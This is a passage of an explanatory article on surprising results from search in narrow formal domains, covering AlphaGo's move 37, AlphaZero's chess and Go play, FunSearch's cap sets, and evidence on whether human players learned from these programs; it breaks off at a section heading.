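# Surprising discoveries from search confined to narrow formal domains

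## What is a narrow formal domain, and when is a discovery inside one surprising?

In March 2016, in a game against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, the Go program AlphaGo made a move so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win the game.

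Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory, now part of Google, that built AlphaGo. AlphaGo could only choose legal moves in one board game. DeepMind later built AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone; AlphaDev, which combined machine instructions into routines for sorting numbers; and FunSearch, which wrote small functions that build mathematical objects. Each program searched a narrowly restricted space, and each produced at least one result that its builders or outside experts called new or unexpected. The significance of these results depends on what was restricted and on what "unexpected" means.

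### Noughts and crosses as a formal domain

A formal domain is a setting where exact rules define every possible object or move and a computation can check any result. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a very small example. The rules determine what a board looks like, who moves next, which squares are open and when the game is over, and nobody needs judgement or an experiment to find out who won. Most of what people would like to discover lies outside such domains, such as whether a novel is good or a drug is safe, which no computation can settle.

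The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could in principle produce. The candidates depend on what the search is looking for as well as on the game. A program that only picks its next move in noughts and crosses has at most nine candidates. A program that looks for a complete strategy for the same game, such as a table with a reply to every position, has vastly more.

The evaluator is the program or rule that scores a candidate. In noughts and crosses it is the rule that three in a row wins. For a sorting routine it can be a test of correctness and speed, and for a mathematical object it can be a count of its elements. The winning rule of a game can't score an unfinished game, so a program must either play out every continuation or guess who will win. Go has far too many continuations to play out, so AlphaGo relied partly on a trained guess at who would win from a given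 position. Such guesses steer the search and can be wrong, but the evaluator is still the result of the finished game.

### How large a narrow domain can be

Noughts and crosses has nine squares, each of which can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the board. Only 5,478 of these can come up in play, since the rest break the rules, such as a board with five crosses and no noughts. A computer can run through all 5,478 in a moment. Because it is so small, noughts and crosses was the first classic game that a computer mastered, in 1952 (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). A patient person with a pencil could find anything that a computer search of the game could find.

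That is because noughts and crosses is small, meaning that it has few candidates. A domain is narrow, by contrast, when it has few kinds of object and few kinds of test. Go is just as narrow, with two colours of stone and one way to win, but it is immense. Its board has 361 points, so there are 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, ways to fill it, which MathWorld gives as the upper bound on legal positions. A position is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, counted the legal positions exactly and found about 2.08 × 10^170, some 1.2 per cent of all fillings. Nobody could list them (the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms), so Tromp instead counted paths through a graph of partly filled boards, which still took more than 250,000 processor-hours.

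Chess is smaller, and its number of legal positions is an estimate. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) drew two million positions at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 that includes every legal one. He and his collaborators then determined whether each could be reached in a game. A little over 5 per cent could, which puts the total at (4.82 ± 0.03) × 10^44 at 95 per cent confidence.

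Short programs, like board positions, can be too numerous to check one by one. Suppose that a machine instruction can take 100 forms, counting both the operation and the places where it reads and writes its data. A sequence of ten instructions then allows 100^10 = 10^20 programs. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need nearly 3,200 years to test them all. Each additional instruction multiplies the count by 100. With 23 instructions, there are more possible programs than chess has legal positions, and with 86, which fit on two printed pages, there are more than Go has.

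A person can write down all the rules of a domain, which fixes the answer to every question about it, and still know almost none of the answers. This is why a search in a fully specified space can surprise people. A search in a space this large covers only a small fraction of it, and what it finds depends heavily on the method used to decide where to look.

### Bounds on expression, score and reach

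People can limit a search in at least three ways, and they can tighten or loosen each without changing the others. A bound on expression limits which candidates the search can represent. A bound on score, set by the evaluator, limits what counts as success. A bound on reach limits what the search can interact with outside its task while it runs, such as files, networks or people.

FunSearch is a convenient example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop in which a language model writes a short program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the better programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. One of its tasks was the cap set problem. The points are all lists of *n* entries in which each entry is 0, 1 or 2, and the goal is to find the largest collection with no three points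 on a line. With *n* = 2 the points form a three-by-three grid, lines may wrap round the edges, and the largest collection has four points. With *n* = 8 there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3^1,600, a number with more than 760 digits. Their runs used on the order of a million samples from the language model.

The bound on expression was a skeleton, the fixed part of a program that people write around the part that the search may change. The skeleton started from an empty collection and kept adding the point with the highest priority that did not complete a line. The language model could rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities. This is less of a restriction than it may look. For any valid collection whatever, some priority function ranks its members above all other points, and the skeleton will then build that collection, or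 a larger one around it. The skeleton therefore ruled out a great many programs without ruling out any of the largest collections. (A short program may not exist for a given collection, of course, and FunSearch favoured short ones.)

Each program's score was the number of points in its output. The evaluator gave no credit for elegance or interesting near misses, and the system discarded any program whose output broke the rule about lines. Anything else a mathematician learned from the winning program was a by-product.

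The closest thing to a limit on reach in the published description of FunSearch is that it also discarded programs that ran too long or used too much memory. This limits how much computation a candidate uses, but it would not by itself stop a program from opening a file or a network connection, and Python, the general-purpose language FunSearch used, has commands for both. The machine that runs the program has to block them. This problem hardly arises in a board game, because the search outputs a single move, which changes only the board.

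### What "surprising" can mean

People call a result surprising for different reasons, and accounts of these programs often slide from one to another.

Sometimes the claim is that experts gave the result a low probability. The evidence for that would be a forecast in which people who know the field estimate, before the outcome is known, the chance that a move is good or that an object exists. The figure usually cited for AlphaGo's famous move is instead an estimate of how often people would choose it. In a post at the end of the 2016 match, Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". That doesn't tell us how good professionals would have thought the move was. Most moves that rare are rare because they are bad. A Go position also often has two hundred or more legal moves, and if two hundred of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance each, a player would choose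 one of them about once in fifty turns. A rare move is interesting when it also wins, and *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGo's play as both improbable for professionals and good enough to beat the best of them. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for a move Lee Sedol played in the one game he won.

A second claim is that the result was absent from the known record. The evidence for this is a thorough search of that record and, if a language model wrote the result, of the model's training data. For the cap set problem with *n* = 8, FunSearch found a collection of 512 points, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is a clear sign that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. That argument is good when the record is a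 table of sizes, but much weaker for a chess idea or a programming trick, which may have appeared earlier in forgotten games or old code. A result can also be new without having seemed unlikely to anyone. Mathematicians know the exact answer to the cap set problem only up to *n* = 6 and have no agreed view of what it should be in general, so nobody had an obvious reason to doubt that a larger collection existed at *n* = 8.

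Novelty alone is also easy to achieve in a large space. Nearly all of the 10^20 ten-instruction programs are unrecorded and useless.

The remaining claim is that the designers did not foresee the result. In a related FunSearch task, a search for objects that show how to combine small cap sets into large ones, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the winning program and noticed that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They checked and found that the object had a symmetry they had not put in. To establish that a result was unforeseen, one would want a record of the designers' expectations written before the run, and an inspection of the skeleton and prompts for hints of the answer. The designers' knowledge of the domain also matters, because a programmer who plays Go badly will fail to foresee moves that any professional would find routine.

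It makes sense, then, to call a discovery "surprising" only if it is valuable by a stated test and either experts thought it unlikely or the designers did not foresee it. Absence from the record makes a result new, but that alone does not make it surprising.

People tend to gather the evidence for all of these claims afterwards, which makes it look stronger than it is. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the last game of the match that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative novelty. AlphaGo won that game. Had it lost, few people would have looked for creativity in the move. After a win, it is easy to remember the first doubts about an odd move as firmer and more widely shared than they were. Someone who already has a result can also make it seem novel by picking a category in which it comes first. ("Largest known cap set for *n* = 8" avoids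 this problem because the category existed beforehand.) Designers may report that they did not expect an outcome when they had never thought about it. Memory can also make a result look obvious once somebody has explained it, so a forecast dated before the result is better evidence than a recollection.

Selective reporting causes a similar problem. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the collection of 512 points. The 136 failures don't make the collection less valid, since anyone can check it, but a reader who heard only about a winning run would badly overestimate how readily such a search produces a record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the number of successful runs, but nobody keeps a comparable tally for game moves. A five-game match contains many hundreds of moves, and people retell the ones that looked strange and then worked. Designers' anecdotes are selected in the same way,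 because people seldom write up an unforeseen output that is also worthless.

### Directed and open-ended search

The programs described so far have a goal that somebody wrote down. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this directed search, in which people define one fixed objective and the search adjusts its candidates to score as high on it as possible. Open-ended search has no final goal. People set up conditions under which a process should keep producing new and interesting things. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs shared a computer's memory and the only goals were to survive and replicate. Its designer wrote the first of these programs by hand, and evolution then produced parasites, followed by parasites of those parasites.

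AlphaGo, AlphaDev and FunSearch are all directed in this plain sense, although Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended under their own formal definition.

Researchers disagree about whether people can constrain open-ended search without losing the novelty they run it for. Ecoffet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, hold that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once. They also describe a more sceptical view, that constraints would either fail or destroy the benefits of the search.

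## What did AlphaGo and AlphaZero find in Go and chess, and how?

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are successive versions of one design. Each program looks ahead from the position on the board, using neural networks (mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, tuned by training) to decide which sequences of moves to examine. The programs cannot examine every sequence because there are too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, which makes about 10^360 possible sequences.

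The networks reduce the amount of searching in two ways. A policy estimate gives every legal move a probability, so the search can spend most of its time on a few moves. A value estimate predicts who will win from a position, so the search can stop there instead of playing out the game. The original AlphaGo used separate networks for the two estimates, but its successors use one network for both.

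### How the search picks the next move to examine

AlphaGo Zero has the simplest version of the search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a tree of positions that grows with each simulation. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that isn't. The network evaluates that new position once, returning a probability for each possible move and a value for the position. The program adds the position to the tree. Then, for every move along the path, it raises the visit count by one and updates the move's average value to include the new one. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move.

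At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy estimate gave it before any search. N is the number of visits to all moves from this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits the move and slowly grows as the search visits other moves.

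Suppose that c = 1 and N = 10,000, so √N = 100. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 9,000 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 100 / 9,001, or about 0.107. Move B has a prior of 0.01, 5 visits and an average value of 0, which means an even game. Its score is 0 + 0.01 × 100 / 6, or about 0.167. So the next simulation goes to B, although B has a lower prior and a lower average value than A.

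If B's average stays at 0, its score drops below A's after four more visits and the search returns to A. If the positions beyond B turn out well and its average climbs to 0.3, B's score stays above A's and B receives many more simulations. In a match game the program plays the move with the most visits, so B must also start to look good early enough to overtake A's 9,000 visits.

A low prior therefore delays a move, sometimes for a long time, but doesn't rule it out. With the same c and the same rival A, the search wouldn't try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 until the position had received about a million visits. (AlphaGo's real constant and values were different, so this isn't a reconstruction of any actual game.) During training, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move.

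### How self-play improves the estimates

The search usually recommends better moves than the network's first guesses, and training uses that gap. AlphaGo Zero played whole games against itself. At every position it stored the share of visits that each move had received, and at the end of the game it stored who had won. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

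Here z is the final result, +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move, and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over the moves a, where π(a) is the probability the search gave to the move, based on how often it visited the move, and p(a) is the probability from the network. The last term is a small penalty on the size of the network's adjustable numbers θ, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

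Suppose move B in the example ends up with 70 per cent of the visits. While the network gives it a probability of 0.01, B's share of the middle term is −0.7 × log 0.01, or about 3.2. If training raises the probability to 0.5, that share falls to about 0.5. The next time a similar position comes up, the search examines B early and can use the simulations it previously needed to find B to explore the moves that follow. Over many rounds this can change a program's play greatly, even though each search covers only a tiny part of the game and the only outside signal is the result of the finished games.

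Look-ahead remains important after training. Silver and colleagues measured the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When they made the same network play its first guess without any search, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

The AlphaGo of 2015 and 2016 used more human knowledge. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy through self-play, which beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Yet the search worked better with priors from the weaker, human-trained network. They suggest that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while self-play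 had concentrated the copy on a single best one.

They trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game tended to memorise the result. To judge a new position, the search averaged the network's value with the result of a rollout, which played the game to its end using fast, rough move choices.

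### Move 37 and move 78

Playing Black in the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made its famous 37th move, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Go players know this shape well, but its distance from the edge was unusual. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) places the stone on the fifth line from the edge, and a comment in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* says that the shape normally sits closer to the edge.

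Accounts differ on where the "1 in 10,000" figure came from. Google referred only to "our data", while IT Brew and a commentator quoted by Google Arts & Culture attribute the estimate to AlphaGo. The most likely source is the policy network's prior, because that is the number AlphaGo uses to estimate what a person would play. David Silver, who led the research, said in the documentary about the match that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide", which fits this reading.

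If that is right, the figure is a neural network's estimate of how often players like those in its training data would choose the move. The data for the published version came from KGS, and Silver and colleagues label their KGS set as amateur games. The estimate may also be unreliable for very rare moves, because a network that correctly predicts 57 per cent of human moves could still be wrong about them by a factor of ten. Checking this would mean collecting many moves with the same tiny estimate and counting how often people played them.

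The selection rule explains how the program could play the move anyway. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the move must have had a very high average value to make up for its low prior. That average came from rollouts and from the value network, which had learned from self-play. The part of AlphaGo that had learned from people therefore counted against the move, but the value network and the look-ahead outweighed that part. This is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate its human examples.

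The evidence that the move was good is less direct. AlphaGo won, and the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes the move as apparently the turning point. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. But the win doesn't show that a more ordinary 37th move would have lost. DeepMind's team could not judge the position for itself during the game. The British Go Association quotes Hassabis as saying that they weren't very confident towards the end because the professional commentators kept changing their minds. Lee later said that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that the move changed his view. He called it creative, although "calculating probabilities" fairly describes how the program found the move.

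Lee produced the human counterpart in the fourth game with move 78, which turned a game that AlphaGo was leading and gave him his only win of the match. Go players soon called it the Touch of God, and the London Review of Books (2016) described it as probably the most talked-about move in the history of Go. Google gave this move, too, a chance of 1 in 10,000.

Move 78 may not have been a winning move against best play. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, said in a June 2016 talk that the team had corrected the weakness, and that the corrected program answered move 78 and kept Black's advantage. The selection rule may explain why the original program failed. The rule also applies to the opponent's moves, so the program can leave a strong reply with a tiny prior almost unexamined until it is played. A person who finds such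 a move can therefore win with it even if a good answer exists.

### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found and then dropped

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and never saw a human game, so its training history shows which parts of human Go knowledge self-play can recover. After 3 hours it was capturing stones greedily, as beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of which groups live or die and how to weigh influence against territory. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. People learn ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, among their first lessons, so Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

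The clearest record concerns joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have worked out. Silver and colleagues tracked five that are common in professional play, and all five appeared during training. They also recorded which corner sequence the program played most often at each stage. At 10 hours it was a weak move. At 47 hours it was a common professional form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. Later in training, the program played a new variation of that sequence more often.

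Human players and AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same joseki without sharing any games, so these sequences are unlikely to be just habit or fashion. AlphaGo Zero's later preference for other variants is harder to interpret. The evidence is a count of how often each sequence occurred in self-play games at 0.4 seconds a move, and a sequence could become rarer because another was slightly better or because training drifted between two equally good ones. Silver and colleagues call the variants that AlphaGo Zero finally preferred "previously unknown". If so, they were new, but not necessarily surprising, since nobody had estimated beforehand how likely a better variation was.

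### AlphaZero's matches

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Chess and shogi can end in draws, so the network predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning. AlphaGo Zero could learn from eight versions of each Go position, because rotating or mirroring a position produces an equivalent one. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry, so AlphaZero does not use it.

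DeepMind first published AlphaZero's results in a 2017 preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The full paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero played against Stockfish, an open-source chess program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC); Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero. The table also lists AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master, a version whose training had started from human games and which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

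| Match | Result for the first-named player |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 wins, 1 loss |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) v the AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) v AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2017 preprint | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2018 paper | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
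| AlphaZero v Elmo, 2017 preprint | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero v Elmo, 2018 paper | won 91.2 per cent of games |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training), 2017 preprint | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| AlphaZero v AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training), 2018 paper | won 61 per cent of games |

The conditions of the 2017 chess match were open to several objections. Each program had one minute for every move, which removed the advantage of a program that can save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. At the 70 million positions a second reported in the preprint, it examined about 4.2 billion positions in its minute, more than one for every byte of that memory. The listed settings included no opening book, the library of prepared first moves that chess programs commonly use. Stockfish was also not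 the newest version, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, with AlphaZero using four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

Silver and colleagues addressed most of this with new matches in their 2018 paper. They gave each side three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC. They also tested AlphaZero against the January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and held matches that started from the 2016 TCEC opening positions. AlphaZero won every match.

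Stockfish can't use the specialised chips that AlphaZero depends on, so the two can't run on equal hardware. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so the difference in hardware would have to be equivalent to more than ten times the thinking time to explain the result.

AlphaZero's margin was smaller in the new main match. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 64 per cent in 2017 and a little over 57 per cent in 2018. The drop suggests that the early figures overstated AlphaZero's advantage, though too much changed between the matches to attribute it to any single condition. The preprint also contained a less one-sided result from a further 1,200 games that began from popular human openings, of which AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24. The Go result may also overstate its advantage, because the opponent was AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training, not the stronger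 version trained for 40 days.

Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish. The comparison is fair for match play but leaves out the search done during training. The preprint reports 44 million training games of chess, with 800 simulations for each move. If an average game had 100 moves, counting both sides, that makes about 3.5 trillion simulations. AlphaZero could examine so few positions during a match because its network had been trained on the results of this earlier search.

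### AlphaZero's style in chess

AlphaZero also rediscovered much of human chess through self-play. In training, it found and frequently played all 12 of the openings that the preprint lists as the ones people play most often. Strong players were struck by how readily it gave up pieces or pawns for an advantage that would only appear much later.

The fifth example game printed by Silver and colleagues shows the idea. AlphaZero, playing White, gives up a pawn on move 7 and is two pawns behind after the exchanges that end on move 15. On moves 18 and 19 it pushes its rook's pawn (the edge pawn on the king's side) to h4 and then h5. Black's queen retreats to h7, a cramped square beside its own king, and the pawn on h5 now guards g6, the square the queen just left. The queen doesn't move again until White exchanges it on move 35. Black's rook and knight on the far side of the board stay on their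 starting squares until move 33.

White uses this to sacrifice still more material. By move 26 it is behind by a rook and a pawn, normally a hopeless deficit. Its next move is a bishop retreat that neither captures nor gives check. Black has more pieces, but too few of them can join the fight. By move 33 White has won both black rooks for one bishop, and it wins the game on move 117.

Few of the individual ideas in this plan were new. Chess players already knew the pawn sacrifice on move 7 as the Polugaevsky gambit, and human attackers had long pushed the rook's pawn at an enemy king. AlphaZero's contribution was its evaluation, learned without human games, that this position justified giving up so much material. The game also comes from the disputed 2017 match, and is one of ten that DeepMind selected from a hundred to publish.

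The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, a much wider sample, for their book *Game Changer* (2019). In DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018), an announcement of the full results, Sadler describes pieces that swarm around the enemy king, and a style that keeps AlphaZero's pieces active while restricting the opponent's. He compares the games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". The book devotes a chapter to the march of the rook's pawn. DeepMind gave Sadler and Regan access, and the announcement was publicity, which is reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. Their description does match the printed game, as any reader can check.

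The programs evaluate positions differently, which may explain AlphaZero's style. The version of Stockfish that played these matches added up features that people had designed, such as points for each piece, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. A sacrifice loses points at once, so Stockfish must either see far enough ahead to win them back or find enough other features to make up for the loss. AlphaZero's network has no table of piece values and learned only from the final results of games, so it can rate a position highly with a rook missing if similar positions tended to end in wins. Silver and colleagues similarly write that the sacrifices suggest AlphaZero evaluates positions more flexibly and with more regard to context.

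### TD-Gammon as a precedent

A program that learned by playing against itself had changed expert play once before, in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built that program, TD-Gammon, in the early 1990s. After each move, training shifted its estimate of the winning chances towards its estimate for the next position, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. The "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning, the name of this method.

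TD-Gammon's best-known effect was on how experts play certain opening rolls, such as a four and a one. The usual play was to "slot", which means leaving a single piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead moved one of the two pieces at the far end of the board. Experts compared the two plays by playing out the resulting positions many times, and most stopped slotting with those rolls. This is better evidence than exists for most of the moves in this section, because people tested the program's play directly against the accepted one instead of inferring its merit from a won game.

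TD-Gammon still represented the board partly with features designed by hand, and Silver and colleagues count it among the earlier self-play programs that used such features.

### What people had fixed and what the search supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed less from people than AlphaGo did, but more than the phrase "no knowledge except the rules" might suggest. Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator of Go, which supplied the legal moves and the position after each one. Its network processed the board as a 19-by-19 grid, using a design borrowed from image recognition, and its training used the board's symmetries.

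AlphaGo Zero's builders also cut off games after 722 moves and chose a scoring method that, unlike ordinary human scoring, always gives a definite result even if the players stop before settling their borders. They tuned the search's constants automatically. AlphaZero stopped using the board's symmetries and dropped most of the game-specific tuning, but kept the simulator, the grid representation of the board and a limit on game length.

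The bound on expression, in contrast, was as loose as the rules allow. Earlier Go programs excluded moves that fill in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always blunders. AlphaGo Zero could consider every legal move, so it had to learn to avoid filling its own eyes. The bound on score was a single number at the end of the game, which counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. People chose winning as the only goal and did not specify what a good position looks like.

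AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and a way to score the result. Through training and search, it learned which moves to consider, how to value a position, and when a pawn matters less than a trapped queen. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol relied more on people, because its priors came from human games and its rollouts used hand-designed patterns. Even so, it played move 37, which had a low probability under the prior trained on human games.

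AlphaGo and AlphaZero output a move and a table of visit counts and values, but neither training nor search produces reasons for the move. People came up with descriptions such as "long-term sacrifice" and "restricted pieces" by studying the games afterwards.

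## Could people learn from the game programs, and how reliable was their play?

A program's strong move gives people usable knowledge only if they can apply something from it to positions they have not seen before. Hughes and colleagues make this kind of learnability part of their definition of open-endedness. David Silver believes that Go players learned from AlphaGo Zero in this way. In a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he says that professionals now study the corner sequences it played, and that these have become the norm in top competitions. Silver led the project, so his account is worth checking against the records of professional games.

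### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. The moves were scored with KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. At each position, KataGo chose the best move it could find, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The decision quality index is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 55 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 52 per cent after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

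The novelty index measures how early a game departs from every earlier game in the database. It equals 60 minus the number of the move at which the game first departs, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50.

Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty jumped at about the same time, after drifting down as expected when a growing record leaves fewer early sequences untried. Shin and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game. After superhuman programs arrived, moves that stayed within the record, or came after a game had already left it, improved by about 0.60 points. The moves that first left the record improved by about 1.11 points. Those departures had previously scored 0.61 points worse than other moves, but now scored only 0.09 points worse, so professionals could leave known sequences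 with little loss of quality. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so even small differences per move add up.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the programs caused the change, because other things also changed after 2016. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two further pieces of evidence. Choi and colleagues found that decision quality stayed fairly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. In a natural experiment, Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is stronger evidence because it compares the two groups over the same years, although military service presumably also reduces practice time.

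### Copying moves or thinking differently

The simplest explanation for better play is that professionals memorised the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, which is consistent with memorisation.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game in the record, so players could hardly have memorised replies for the whole board. It also rose for replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to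 the record, dated just before the programs' arrival, so that sequences copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised KataGo's top-ranked moves, but they are weaker evidence against looser kinds of copying. A player may have memorised another program's top-ranked move, or KataGo's second choice. A position that is new as a whole can also contain a corner that both players know by heart. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made play more novel, and whether that novelty made it better.

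Using KataGo to judge human play creates another difficulty. Players who train with programs like KataGo may pick up its mistakes along with its insights, and its evaluations would count both as improvement.

AlphaGo's effect on style also looks smaller in longer records. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) compares the new programs' effect with four centuries of recorded Go and reports only a "modest and short-lived disruption". The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was falling well before AlphaGo.

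Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure they call tension. Tension is high when the fates of many groups and open areas depend on one another, so that a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting others. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo can't have started it, though it may have accelerated it. For most of the game, random moves produce more tension than professionals do, so higher tension doesn't mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates in balanced positions still climb through the late middlegame, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals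 may have adopted a more complicated style without fully learning to handle it.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In chess, researchers have looked for transferable knowledge inside the program's neural network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether self-play had led AlphaZero to the ideas that human players use. They represented each idea as a function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some of these functions from Stockfish and wrote another 116 themselves.

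For each idea they trained a probe, which predicts the number from a weighted sum of one layer's activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes). They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. If a probe works on the trained network, but not on the raw board or an untrained network, training has made the information easy to extract.

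Many of the probes worked. Accuracy often stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also recovered a value for each type of piece by predicting AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference in pieces alone. After about 128,000 steps, these values were close to those that beginners learn. The piece count became important first, followed by mobility and king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described a similar order after studying games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results.

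People and AlphaZero therefore share some ideas, which should make it easier for people to learn from it. But finding information in the network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, and such probes can only find ideas that people already have. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in the network's later layers.

The researchers also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred a pawn move that many players today consider equally good. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that one reply was clearly better. An unusual preference in AlphaZero's play may therefore be an accident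 of a single training run rather than a discovery.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

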